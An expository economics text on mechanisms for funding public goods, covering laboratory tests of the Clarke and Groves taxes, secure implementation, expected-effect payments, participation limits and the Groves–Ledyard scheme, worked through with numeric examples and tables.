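McFadden (2007), in *The Human Side of Mechanism Design*, developed the idea into what he called economic juries, in which a random group of citizens is paid to evaluate public projects. He argued that asking the whole population also produces a jury, because many people won't answer, and that it is better to choose one at random than to let it select itself. But he doubted that jurors always recognise their own interest. If they don't see that they benefit from reporting their true values, stronger incentives may not be enough to make them do it.

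## Laboratory tests of the Clarke and Groves taxes

McFadden doubted that people recognise when honesty is in their interest, and experiments can test this. Outside the laboratory, only the person reporting knows what a public good is worth to them, so nobody else can tell whether the report is true. In an experiment, the experimenter assigns the values and can spot any false report immediately. For example, one player might earn $8 if the group goes ahead with an imaginary project, while another loses $6. If people recognise their own interest, their reports under a Clarke tax should match their assigned values.

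### The first results

Scherr and Babb ran an early test in *Pricing Public Goods* (1975). They compared two pricing systems that gave people the same incentives, so people should have stated the same values under both. Schneider and Pommerehne (1981), who thought the experiment careful, report in *Free Riding and Collective Action* that the stated values differed. Later experimenters judged the experiment poorly controlled, so it is weak evidence on whether Clarke's tax works.

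The first well-controlled test came 25 years later. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) explained the Clarke tax to groups of five or ten people, who then decided whether to carry out a project. The project had a positive value for some people and a negative value for others, and each person knew only their own value. Fewer than 10% of the reports were true, and 13 of 20 people never reported their real value. Misreporting also cost more than the experimenters had expected, and they could not explain why people misreported. They concluded that the scheme did not deserve "further practical consideration".

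In *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, Kawagoe and Mori (2001) studied how much the presentation of the rule affected truth-telling. When people heard only the rule, 16% of reports were truthful. When they also received a table of what they would earn from each combination of reports, the share rose to 47%. Experimenters in Japan later found that practice at calculating payoffs beforehand made almost no difference, but a detailed table again helped a great deal.

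Confusion about the rule therefore explains much of the misreporting, but more than half of the reports were still false when people could see the answers.

### Why a table does not settle the matter

*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) went further and left out the rule altogether. Saijo and Yamato (2007), *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation", in Japanese), gives the fullest account of the experiment. People played in pairs. After paying for the project, player 1 would lose 6 and player 2 would gain 8, so going ahead was efficient. If both reported these values, player 2 would pay a Clarke tax of 6 and keep 2.

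The table below shows player 2's net gain for a few of the possible reports.

| Player 2 reports | Player 1 reports −3 | Player 1 reports −6 | Player 1 reports −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 (the truth) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 14 | 5 | 2 | −4 |

In every column, the true report ties with at least one other for the highest payoff. When player 1 is honest, player 2 earns the same amount from any report of 6 or more, which includes 15 of the 25 available reports. Player 2 can see that 8 is better than 14 only by checking what would happen if player 1 exaggerated a lot. Someone who faces honest partners in every round has no reason to prefer 8 to 14.

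Economists say that truth is only weakly dominant when other reports can tie with it. Kawagoe and Mori blamed this weakness for their results.

### Equilibria in which people lie

Ties also allow false reports to form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 reports −15 and player 2 reports 0. The project does not go ahead, which suits player 1. Player 2 could get it approved only by reporting at least 15, and would then pay 15 for something worth 8. Neither can gain by changing their report, so the project is wrongly rejected. This can happen even when both players want the project. If it is worth 8 to one and 6 to the other but each reports −20, neither can get it approved for less than 20.

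Such equilibria are common. Of the 625 combinations of reports in the experiment, 327 are Nash equilibria, and 165 of these stop the project. Saijo and Yamato also point out that a pair can do better in one of them than by being honest. Honest players together gain 2 from the project and pay 6 in tax, a net loss of 4, while the pair who report −15 and 0 lose nothing. This is partly because the group is small. The tax is far less wasteful when many people take part.

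Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) proposed a stricter standard, secure implementation, to rule out equilibria with the wrong outcome. It requires that telling the truth be a dominant strategy and that every Nash equilibrium give the right outcome. The designer then does not have to know whether people look for dominant strategies or respond to what others do.

They proved that a rule for choosing outcomes can meet this standard only if truth is a dominant strategy and the rule has what they call the rectangular property. Suppose two people each send a false report, and each would do equally well by telling the truth while the other's report stayed false. The two false reports must then lead to the same outcome as the two true ones. This is necessary because truth is always a best reply, so a lie that does equally well is a best reply too. The two lies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and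 a secure scheme must give the right outcome there.

The yes-or-no Clarke tax fails this test. Player 1's true value for the project is −6 and player 2's is 8. If player 2 reports 0, player 1 does equally well by reporting −15 or −6. If player 1 reports −15, player 2 does equally well by reporting 0 or 8. But the false reports stop the project, which would go ahead if both told the truth.

Other efficient schemes do no better when the government chooses from a limited list of projects and people may have any values. The standard can be met when the quantity of the good can vary continuously and each person has a favourite quantity, with a loss that grows in a known way as the actual quantity moves away from it. The three neighbours fit this description if the government knows their slopes. If each pays 4 per unit, Ann would like six units, Ben four and Cat two. The government can ask each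 person for their favourite quantity and supply the average, four units, which is efficient. Under a Groves tax, anyone who gives a false answer ends up worse off, so honest answers are the only Nash equilibrium.

### A tax with one equilibrium

Cason and colleagues compared the yes-or-no tax with a Groves tax of this secure kind. Each session had 20 people, ten in each role, who met a new partner every round. Each scheme had one eight-round session in Tokyo in 1998 and one ten-round session at Purdue University in 2003, for a total of 180 pairs of reports per scheme.

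In the secure version, one player's favourite level of the good was 12 and the other's was 17. The level supplied was the average of the two reports, and each player paid a tax equal to the squared distance between that level and the partner's reported favourite. Players saw only tables that labelled the choices with neutral numbers, so nobody could pick out the honest one. The experiment therefore tested whether people could find their best choice without a preference for honesty to guide them.

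Both players chose a dominant strategy in 81% of pairs under the secure tax, but in only 50% under the yes-or-no tax. The difference was statistically significant in eight of the ten rounds. The secure tax achieved this without heavy penalties, as a report that was off by 4 lowered a player's payoff by only about 6 points out of 210. Under the yes-or-no tax, a player who lied when their partner was honest lost either nothing or 28 points.

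The comparison does not show which feature of the secure tax made the difference, because it removes the ties and the extra equilibria together. The mistakes people made under the yes-or-no tax tell us more. In 90 pairs, at least one player chose something other than a dominant strategy:

- 60 pairs were in an equilibrium where the project went ahead.
- One pair was in an equilibrium where it did not.
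- 29 pairs were not in an equilibrium, and the project failed in all of them.

Only about a third of such combinations were outside any equilibrium, compared with almost half if people had picked at random. People mostly drifted towards lies that cost them nothing. Equilibria that stop the project, the main worry in the theory, hardly ever occurred.

Bochet and a co-author (2023) describe the players in this experiment as stuck at bad Nash equilibria. That is accurate only if "bad" means that the equilibrium produces the wrong tax. For example, if player 1 reports −3 instead of −6, the project still goes ahead but player 2 pays 3 instead of 6. The scheme was much better at choosing the project than at revealing what the project was worth to the players. The group made the right decision in 150 of the 180 pairs, and by the later rounds about nine pairs in ten were in some equilibrium.

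The remaining failures look like simple mistakes. In each of the 29 cases, at least one player could have earned more by choosing a different number, as the table in front of them showed.

Further Japanese experiments, supported by computer simulations, also suggest that people misreport because of ties, where another report leaves them as well off as the truth. People learned to report truthfully more easily under a version of the tax for a continuously variable good, in which truth was the only best reply, than under the yes-or-no tax.

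### Larger groups and private values

A pair of people with a payoff table is about the easiest setting for testing the tax. *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) tested it in groups of five, who faced the same decision repeatedly and chose how much of a good to supply. Each person knew only their own values. The experiment covered five schemes, including the tax and the Groves–Ledyard scheme.

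Half of the reports under the tax were true, and most of the false ones earned the person as much as the truth would have. Ann could also send a false report without losing anything. Once she has seen that Ben's and Cat's reports leave her with a price of 6 at four units, she can send any falling schedule that passes through that point. She gets the same quantity and pays the same tax, but the government learns nothing reliable about what other quantities are worth to her.

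This explains how the tax could be the most efficient of the five schemes although people reported their true values only half the time. It ranked first even though Healy counted the surplus it collected as waste.

Healy found that a simple rule described people's behaviour well. They act as if the others will send the average of their last few reports, and choose a best reply to that. Someone who follows this rule avoids lies that would lose them money but has no reason to give up harmless ones. The rule also suggests that, when the tax applies to a variable quantity, a harmless false schedule could start to lose its sender money if the others change their reports, because it no longer leads to the same quantity as the true schedule. Groups whose members keep changing would probably have more of these losses.

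### Generous and fair-minded lies

Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017), in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, compared the Clarke tax with a simpler scheme in which people offer money for a project and get it back if the offers do not cover the cost. In Tokyo, 160 students played in pairs for 20 rounds and met the same partner only twice. The project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one player and 13 to the other. Again, people saw only payoff tables, which in half the sessions also showed their partner's payoffs.

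In a later version of the study, Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018) report that when players could see their partner's payoffs, both chose a dominant strategy under the tax in 61% of pairs. In 93% of pairs, the players reached an equilibrium in which the project went ahead. The player with the lower value chose a dominant strategy 74% of the time, and the other player did so 82% of the time.

Success rates from different experiments are not directly comparable, because some experiments count truthful reports and others count pairs in which both players chose a dominant strategy. If partners choose independently, a rate of 50% for pairs means that about 70% of individuals chose a dominant strategy.

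| Experiment | Setting | Individual reports | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues | yes or no, rule explained | under 10% | |
| Kawagoe and Mori | yes or no, rule explained | 16% | |
| Kawagoe and Mori | yes or no, rule and table | 47% | |
| Healy | variable quantity, groups of five | 50% | |
| Cason and colleagues | yes or no, pairs, table only | about 70% (estimate) | 50% |
| Homma and colleagues | yes or no, pairs, table only | 78% | 61% |
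| Cason and colleagues | variable quantity, pairs, table only | about 90% (estimate) | 81% |

Some of the remaining lies may have been deliberate. Each player's share of the cost was 10, so when the project went ahead, the player with the lower value, 9, lost 1 and the partner gained 3 minus a Clarke tax. The partner's tax was 1 if the lower-value player honestly reported 9, and zero if that player reported 10 or more. Overstating therefore cost the lower-value player nothing and earned the partner 1 more. The lower-value player reported exactly 10 in 70 of 400 rounds.

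The partner could also have a reason to lie. If both were honest, the first player got 19 and the partner got 22. If the partner reported 10 or less, the project did not go ahead and both had 20. A partner who disliked being ahead strongly enough would give up 2 to make the outcome equal. Truth is a dominant strategy under the Clarke tax for people who care only about their own payoff, so either of these players could understand the tax and still lie.

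The journal version of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* tracks each player separately. Under the tax, 12 of the 20 players with the lower value settled on a dominant strategy or chose one in at least 80% of rounds, and three consistently overstated their value. The overstatement is consistent with either generosity or indifference between reports that paid them the same.

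When players knew each other's payoffs, the simpler scheme did better than the Clarke tax. Under it, the project went ahead less often, in 316 of 400 rounds, but players kept more of the gain. The project was worth only 2 to the pair, and honest players lost 1 of that to the Clarke tax. The player with the lower value was also worse off than with no project.

Hiding the partner's payoffs reversed part of this result. Under the simpler scheme, people no longer knew how much to offer, and the project went ahead in 103 of 400 rounds. Under the tax, the share of pairs choosing dominant strategies did not change significantly. A dominant strategy should have this advantage because it does not depend on the partner's payoffs. Hidden payoffs are the more realistic case, since a government that does not know what people want will usually be dealing with citizens who do not know each other's values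 either.

### Collusion in the laboratory

In the two-policy vote, two voters could escape the Clarke tax by both claiming 100. Feri and colleagues (2013) tested whether people would discover this kind of trick in *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited*. Groups chose among several alternatives, some of which set one half of the group against the other. Everybody knew everyone's values, and one side could collude simply by having all its members do the same thing. Collusion took hold only when the members of a side could talk to each other, and there was little sign of it otherwise.

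## Taxes based on expected effects, and voluntary participation

Groves taxes make honesty a dominant strategy, but in general no choice of the free terms balances the budget. A government can balance it by accepting a weaker, Bayesian form of honesty, in which telling the truth is best on average, provided the others are truthful too. In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed how in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, and Kenneth Arrow published the same result that year.

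### Paying for expected effects

Suppose Ann and Ben are considering a project and would split its cost equally. After paying half, each would either gain 3 or lose 2. Both values are equally likely, each person knows only their own, and Ann's value is independent of Ben's. The efficient choice is to go ahead unless both would lose.

The government pays Ann the average gain that Ben gets given her report, and takes the money from Ben. If she reports +3, the project goes ahead whatever Ben reports. He gains 3 or loses 2 with equal chances, an average gain of 0.5, so Ann receives 0.5. If she reports −2, the project goes ahead only if Ben wants it. He gains 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average gain of 1.5, so Ann receives 1.5. Ann pays Ben by the same rule. The budget balances because every payment goes from one of them to the other.

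| Ann's value | Ben's value | Project | Ann's net payment to Ben | Ann's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +3 | yes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| +3 | −2 | yes | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −2 | +3 | yes | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| −2 | −2 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann pays Ben 1 on average, whatever she reports. Her report therefore affects her expected gain only through the project and the payment she receives.

| Ann's true value | She reports +3 | She reports −2 |
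|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5 | 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2 |
| −2 | −2 + 0.5 − 1 = −2.5 | −1 + 1.5 − 1 = −0.5 |

Honesty is best for both types. The payment adds Ben's expected gain to Ann's own, so she wants the decision that is best for the two of them, and an honest report gets her that decision. In a group of n people, each person pays 1/(n − 1) of every other person's payment. In the Groves formula, a person's own report may now change the free term, as long as it doesn't change the term's average.

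Under the Clarke tax, a person who wants this project pays 2 whenever the other person does not want it. The pair loses that money half the time, so each person's expected payoff is 0.5 lower than under the tax based on expected effects, whether or not they want the project.

The same method works when the quantity can vary. Suppose everyone believes that each of the three neighbours' schedules is equally likely to start at 10, 8 or 6, and each has a cost share of 4 per unit. The expected effect on the others is best for Ben's schedule, which is the average one, and falls with the square of the distance from it. Ann and Cat therefore each receive 4/9 less than Ben. Each person also pays half of what the other two receive, so the taxes are 16.22 for Ann, 15.56 for Ben and 16.22 for Cat, which add up to the cost of 48. Cat ends up 0.22 worse off, although she expected to gain 0.67 before she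 knew the others' schedules.

### Why some people would rather stay out

In the two-person project, someone who would lose 2 expects to be 0.5 worse off under the scheme. That person would refuse to take part if refusing meant no project and no tax.

Different payments cannot solve this. Let L be the expected gain of someone who values the project at −2. Someone who values it at +3 could report −2 and would then get the project half the time. Because the project is worth 5 more to them than to someone with the low value, they would expect to gain L + 2.5. The government must let them expect at least that much if they report truthfully, so the average expected gain of the two types is at least L + 1.25. But the project yields only 2 on average, or 1 per person. L can therefore be at most −0.25, and somebody outside the pair would have to add 0.5 to raise it to zero.

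In *The Private Supply of a Public Good*, Güth and Hellwig (1986) proved a general version of this while studying a monopolist that supplies a public good for profit. If people's values are independent and it is uncertain whether the good is worth its cost, no scheme can always make the efficient choice, balance the budget and leave everyone willing to take part once they know their own value. In *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, Hellwig (2021) describes such results as variations on a theorem about private trade that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. They showed that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value cannot always trade efficiently unless somebody subsidises them or one of them risks a loss.

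The problem is no easier if honesty must be a dominant strategy. *Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2025) gives an example in which a paper would cost its author 4 to write and is worth 3 to one reader and 2 to another. If either reader may refuse to take part, the most the government can charge an honest reader is the lowest value that would still get the paper written. That is 2 for the first reader and 1 for the second, which leaves the author 1 short. Clarke's bills cover the cost only because they can leave someone like Cat worse off.

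### Why large groups do worse

The shortfall is small for two people but severe for a large group. Suppose a project costs 4 per person, and each person is equally likely to value it at 7 or 2. If they split the cost equally, each again gains 3 or loses 2. The average value is 4.5, so the project is almost certainly worthwhile for a large group.

When many people report, one report hardly ever changes the decision. Someone who values the project at 7 can report 2 and still have practically the same chance of getting it, so they would pay only what people who value it at 2 pay, which is at most 2. The government can therefore collect little more than 2 per person for a project that costs 4 per person, and it can balance the budget only by almost never building. *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms* (Ledyard and Palfrey, 1990) gives a short proof along these lines.

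The budget for this project can balance only if a person who reports 2 is at most 3/7 as likely to get it as a person who reports 7. With two people, the government can meet this condition by always building if both report 7 and building with probability 3/4 if one reports 7 and the other 2. With more people, it has to turn down more and more good projects.

| People | Chance that the project is worthwhile | Highest chance of building if people may refuse | Expected total gain if nobody may refuse | Expected total gain if people may refuse |
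|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 62.5% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 62% | 24% | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 75% | 9% | 11.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.007% | 50 | 0.01 |

Rafael Rob proved a result of this kind in 1989. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990), Mailath and Postlewaite proved one for any yes-or-no decision that needs everybody's agreement. As the number of people grows, the chance that they agree to an efficient change goes to zero. This holds under very mild conditions, and Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which everyone knows the change would be efficient. The result contradicts a common reading of the Coase theorem, that people who can bargain freely will always reach the efficient outcome.

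Provision does not collapse if even the people who value the good least would gain when everyone pays an equal share of the cost. If the project cost 1.5 per head, everyone would accept equal shares, and the government would not have to ask people how much they value it. It also helps if the government can exclude people who don't pay. At a cost of 3 per head, an entrance fee of 6 would on average cover the cost, because the half who value the project at 7 would pay it. The other half would go without something they could have used at no extra cost, and the good would no longer be a public good in the strict sense.

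### What a power to tax changes

A government that can make people pay does not need their consent, so it can run the expected-effect scheme unchanged. Bierbrauer (2009), in *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods*, asks when people would want it to have this power. Suppose citizens choose the rules before they know whether they will cross a planned bridge every day or hardly ever. In the two-person project, each of them then expects to gain 1, because they are equally likely to end up with 2.5 or −0.5. They would accept the scheme and let the government enforce it later.

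The answer changes if the supplier of the good wants to enrich itself. A selfish ruler with the power to tax would also provide the efficient amount, but would set taxes so high that citizens got none of the benefit. If people may refuse to pay more than the good is worth to them, the ruler has to leave some of the benefit to those who value it highly, since otherwise they would understate its value to them. Citizens get less of the good but keep part of the benefit, so they prefer having the right to refuse. Bierbrauer reaches the same conclusion about a profit-making firm that buys the right to supply the good and bill its users.

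Citizens who chose the rules in advance would therefore have to judge what kind of government they would get. The argument also gives little reassurance to people who already know they will rarely use the bridge, and in practice most people vote on taxes after they know roughly what they want.

The impossibility results assume that one refusal stops the project. But in a democracy, if someone rejects a new scheme, the decision usually goes to a majority vote. Grüner and Koriyama (2012), in *Public goods, participation constraints, and democracy*, take majority voting with equal cost shares as the fallback, and find that there may then be efficient schemes that everybody accepts.

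There is not always an efficient scheme that keeps people honest, balances the budget and is acceptable to everyone in place of majority voting. Suppose seven people each gain 3 or lose 2 from a project, with equal chances. The project is worthwhile if at least three of them want it, but a majority vote requires four. Under majority voting, someone with the low value expects to lose 0.69. Under an efficient scheme that is honest and balanced, the project would be built more often and that person would expect to lose at least 0.96, so people with low values would rather keep the vote.

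### Choosing who gains

Economists call a rule interim efficient if no other workable rule would raise the expected well-being of one type of person without lowering that of another, given that people know their own values. Ledyard and Palfrey worked out all such rules for a project of fixed size when each person has one of two possible values for it. In every case the government can decide by a vote, going ahead if the number of yes votes reaches a threshold that depends on how much weight the government gives each type.

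If the government cares only about the total gain, the vote alone is enough and people can share the cost equally. In the two-person project, one yes vote would be enough for the project to go ahead. Nobody could gain by voting against their own interest, and the choice would always be efficient. If the cost comes in units that people cannot split, a lottery can replace the equal shares. Ledyard and Palfrey call this a "lottery draft", in which chance picks just enough people to cover the cost.

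A government that wants the people who benefit most to pay most must use transfers, and these give people who want the project a reason to vote no. To get them to vote truthfully, it has to make a no vote riskier by building less often. The table shows the resulting loss in the two-person project.

| Rule | Low type expects | High type expects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes is enough, equal cost shares | −1 | 3 | 1 |
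| One yes is enough, expected-effect payments | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| One yes is enough, largest possible transfer | −0.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| If they disagree, build three times out of four | 0 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| Both must say yes, largest possible transfer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under the last rule, when only one person wants the project, that person pays the other 1.5 and the government builds nothing. A government would choose this rule if it valued a gain to the low type more than one and a half times as much as a gain to the high type. If it instead valued gains to the high type sufficiently more than gains to the low type, it would build even some projects that cost more than they were worth.

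These rules can be simple because each person has one of only two possible values for the public good, so a yes or no vote reveals which one. With more possible values, such a vote cannot show how strongly people feel, and Ledyard and Palfrey expect the best rules to be more complicated, at least for small groups.

### When the beliefs are wrong or connected

The expected-effect scheme works only if everyone shares accurate beliefs about how likely each value is. Suppose the government thinks the two values, 3 and −2, are equally likely, so it pays 0.5 for reporting 3 and 1.5 for reporting −2. But people know that 80% of them would gain 3. Not counting what they pay the other person, someone with the high value expects 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 from telling the truth and 0.8 × 3 + 1.5 = 3.9 from reporting −2. If enough of them lied to make the two reports equally attractive, the project would be rejected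 11% of the time instead of 4%.

The proof also requires independence, meaning that a person's own value does not affect what they believe about others' values. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet called this condition "very restrictive" and showed that a weaker one is enough when there is a limited list of possible values. They also suggested that people could use preliminary evidence to agree on a range of plausible beliefs and have the government reject reports outside it.

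Hellwig points out that when a large group's values are independent, there is also little reason to ask about them. Their average will almost certainly be close to what everybody expected, so the government could decide in advance and rarely be wrong. Asking becomes worthwhile when something unknown moves many people's values together. For example, people might all value a flood barrier more if they have noticed the river rising. Hellwig extends the scheme to this case by working out the payments for each possible state and averaging them. The choice is still efficient and the budget still balances, but the government now needs to know how likely each state is and how people's values vary within it.

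He then proves that no fixed set of payments can work for all possible values of those probabilities when there are three or more people and the scheme must treat them alike, always choose efficiently and balance the budget. The proof compares extreme beliefs. One example has three people, a project that costs 12, and possible values of 0, 2 and 11.

If each person is almost sure that the other two value the project at 11, each expects it to go ahead whatever they report. Their tax then cannot depend on their report, or they would choose the report with the lowest tax. Each person pays 4 when all three report 11, so someone who reports 0 while the others report 11 must also pay 4.

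Suppose each person is almost sure that the other two value the project at 0. Then the case that matters is the rare one where exactly one of the other two values it at 11. In that case, a person who values the project at 2 could stop it and pay nothing by reporting 0, so the government can charge them at most 2. It also can't charge more than 2 to a person who values the project at 11, because they could report 2 instead. But if two people value the project at 11 and the third values it at 0, the taxes come to at most 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, which is 4 less than the project costs.

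Connected values can also make the government's task easier. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 that the government can use them by, in effect, making people bet on each other's reports. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same value three times out of four. Anyone who reports −2 must take a bet that pays 10 if the other person also reports −2 and costs 30 otherwise. On average, someone with the low value breaks even and someone who lies loses 20. Because the bet deters lying at no average cost to honest people, the government no longer has to leave money with the people who want the project. It can compensate the others, so everyone is willing to take part.

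According to Hellwig, many patterns of connected values allow efficient choices, voluntary participation and a budget that balances on average, but he leaves open whether the budget can balance every time. The bets also depend on how often the two values match. If they match only 70% of the time, an honest person with the low value loses 2 on average and would refuse the bet. If they match 51% of the time, the government must make the stakes 25 times as large to deter liars equally well. Few people would accept such stakes, but the method assumes that people care only about their average winnings.

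A government that can tax a large population does not need to rely on beliefs about people's values. Hellwig shows that as the population grows, the surplus from the Clarke tax almost certainly becomes negligible, even when a common cause affects everyone's values. In the limit, the government can charge everyone an equal share of the cost and provide the good if the average reported value exceeds the cost per person, although coalitions can still change the result.

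## The Groves–Ledyard government

The expected-effect scheme balances the budget, but it gives people a reason to report honestly only if the government knows the probabilities of the values they might have. The scheme that Groves and Ledyard published in 1977 relies on Nash equilibrium and does not need that knowledge. The taxes add up to the cost of the public good whatever messages people send, and the equilibria are efficient even when there are income effects.

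### A government in a market economy

Most of the schemes so far look at one public good and treat everything else as money. Groves and Ledyard instead add a government to the standard model of a whole market economy, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu developed in the 1950s. Consumers own goods and shares in firms. Firms produce whatever earns the most profit at market prices, and consumers spend their income on private goods. The public good also has a market price, but only the government buys it.

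A government in this model consists of a message space, an allocation rule and tax rules. The message space is the set of messages that citizens may send. Under the Lindahl government, for example, a message is a schedule of marginal values. Given everyone's messages and the market prices, the allocation rule determines the quantity of the public good and the tax rules determine each person's tax. The government follows its rules mechanically and cannot check whether a message is true.

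Consumers know the rules and take market prices, their income from firms and other people's messages as given, but they consider how their own message will change the quantity and their tax. An equilibrium is a set of prices, production plans, purchases and messages at which everyone does the best they can and supply equals demand in every market.

Two earlier schemes, one by Drèze and de la Vallée Poussin and one by Malinvaud, assumed more pessimistic citizens, each of whom expects the others to send whatever messages are worst for him or her. Such citizens do best by being honest. But if people respond to the messages that others actually send, the equilibria of those schemes are generally inefficient.

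### Reporting a whole schedule

In the general version of the 1977 scheme, each person's message is a function that gives the most they claim they would pay for each quantity. The government supplies the quantity that maximizes total claimed value minus cost, and charges everyone a Groves tax.

Equivalently, each person pays the full value they reported plus the free term, and receives the whole group's reported net gain as a dividend. In the three-person example, Ann pays 32 and gets back 24, so her tax is 8 before the free term. Drèze and de la Vallée Poussin's scheme returns only a share of the net gain to each person. If Ann's share is a third, she pays a net 24 and gains 8 when everyone reports honestly. She can raise her gain to about 10.4 by reporting every unit as worth 1 less. If she receives the whole dividend, the same understatement costs her 1/6.

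Without income effects, truth is a dominant strategy here, as under any Groves tax. With income effects it is not, but Groves and Ledyard proved that every equilibrium is still Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Ann can get any quantity she wants by sending the right message, so the proof treats her as choosing the quantity directly. An extra unit costs her the derived supply price, which is the marginal cost minus the marginal values the others report. She therefore wants the quantity at which this price equals her true marginal value. The government chooses the quantity at which all the reported marginal values add up to the marginal cost, so her reported marginal value there also equals the derived price and is therefore true. The same holds for everyone, so the true marginal values add up to the marginal cost,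 which is the Samuelson condition.

This version has two defects. Citizens have to send entire functions, which could be extremely complicated, and the government has to solve a maximisation problem to find the quantity.

The other defect is that the budget may not balance, which is more serious in a model of the whole economy. If citizens pay more tax than the public good costs and nobody spends the difference, supply exceeds demand, so there is no equilibrium. No choice of free terms balances the budget for every possible set of schedules. In an economy where the budget cannot balance, the theorem is vacuously true because there are no equilibria.

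### Sending one number

In the second version, each person sends a single number and the government supplies the sum. Each person's number is in effect the amount they want to add to the others' total, and it is negative if they want less than that total.

Since anyone can obtain any quantity in this way, the messages can be in equilibrium only if everybody wants the same quantity. With equal cost shares of 4 per unit, the three neighbours want six, four and two units, so at least two of them would always want to change their number.

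The government therefore adds a second part to the tax. For a group of n people, each person pays

cost share + (γ/2) × [ (n − 1)/n × (own message − average of the others' messages)² − spread of the others' messages ].

The spread is the sum of the squared distances between the others' messages and their average, divided by n − 2. The scheme needs at least three people because a single message has no spread. The government fixes the penalty parameter γ, a positive number, in advance. A person pays more the further their message is from the others' average, and less the more the others' messages differ.

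With three people, the fraction is 2/3 and the spread is half the squared gap between the other two messages. The table shows the equilibrium for γ = 1.

| | Ann | Ben | Cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 3.33 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 4 |
| Average of the other two | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | |
| Two-thirds of the squared departure | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Spread of the other two | 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Cost share | 16 | 16 | 16 | 48 |
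| Half the difference | 2 | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| Tax | 18 | 12 | 18 | 48 |
| Net gain | 14 | 12 | −2 | 24 |

If Ann raises her number slightly, output rises by the same amount. Her cost share rises at a rate of 4 per unit, and because she is already 3 above the others' average, her penalty rises at a rate of 2. An extra unit therefore costs her 6, which is what it is worth to her. Ben is exactly at the others' average, so an extra unit costs him 4. Cat is 3 below it, so raising her number would reduce her penalty, and an extra unit costs her only 2.

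The squared departures and the spreads each add up to 12. The two totals are equal whatever messages people send, so the budget balances even out of equilibrium. The rules are also simple to use, because Ann needs to know the prices and the average and spread of the others' messages, but not who sent what.

Income effects don't necessarily disturb the equilibrium. Suppose again that Ann's marginal value depends on how much money she has left, and is 10 − y when she has 20. If she starts with 38 and pays her tax of 18, she has 20 left and values another unit at 6, so the messages in the table are still in equilibrium.

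### The schedule behind each number

Groves and Ledyard show that the second version is a special case of the first, because each number stands for a straight-line schedule. In the example, the message m stands for the reported marginal value

4 + γm − (γ/3)y.

The sum of the three messages is the quantity at which these lines add up to 12. Each person's tax is the Groves tax on the reported lines. All the lines have the same slope, and in that case free terms can balance the budget for three or more people. Healy and Jain (2017), in *Generalized Groves–Ledyard mechanisms*, repeat the construction with a wider family of schedules that also balance the budget, and obtain new but more complex schemes.

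With γ = 1, Ann's message of 3.33 represents the schedule 7.33 − y/3, although her true schedule is 10 − y. The two lines cross at four units, where both are 6. She cannot report her true schedule, because every line available to her falls by only 1/3 for each additional unit.

With γ = 3, the available lines have the same slope as the true ones. Ann can then send 2, which stands for 10 − y. Her best message is

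m = [6 + (γ/3 − 1)S] / (1 + 2γ/3),

where S is the sum of the other two messages. When γ is 3, the term with S disappears and her best message is 2 whatever the others send. Ben's is 1.33 and Cat's is 0.67. Truth is now a dominant strategy, and the scheme is the balanced Groves scheme written in a different way. The penalty for departing from the others' average is the Clarke tax, and the reduction for the others' spread is the rebate, so the final taxes are again 16.67, 14.67 and 16.67.

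Everyone has a dominant strategy only if there are no income effects and each person's marginal-value schedule is a straight line with a slope of −γ/n. If Ann's marginal value is instead 12 − 1.5y and γ is still 3, she has no dominant strategy. But 2 is still her best reply to Ben's 1.33 and Cat's 0.67, and the neighbours still get the efficient quantity of four units.

The choice of γ does not affect the equilibrium quantity in the example, but it greatly affects the taxes.

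| γ | Messages (Ann, Ben, Cat) | Taxes | Net gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.33, 1.33, −18.67 | 36, −24, 36 | −4, 48, −20 |
| 1 | 3.33, 1.33, −0.67 | 18, 12, 18 | 14, 12, −2 |
| 3 | 2, 1.33, 0.67 | 16.67, 14.67, 16.67 | 15.33, 9.33, −0.67 |
| 12 | 1.5, 1.33, 1.17 | 16.17, 15.67, 16.17 | 15.83, 8.33, −0.17 |

When γ is small, a given departure from the average carries a small penalty, so Ann and Cat send numbers extreme enough that they pay large penalties, which go to Ben. As γ grows, the messages move closer together and each tax approaches the cost share of 16.

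### Why the equilibria are efficient

The proof for the second version does not need smooth schedules or a single public good. It uses each person's price for a small change in the quantity, which is 6 for Ann, 4 for Ben and 2 for Cat. These prices always add up to the market price of the public good, because the penalties raise some people's prices by as much as they lower others'.

Ann's price rises with the quantity because asking for more takes her further from the others' average. Groves and Ledyard assume that people's preferences are convex, which in the example means that marginal values fall as the quantity rises. Ann's best choice at the rising price is therefore also the best she could afford at a constant price of 6.

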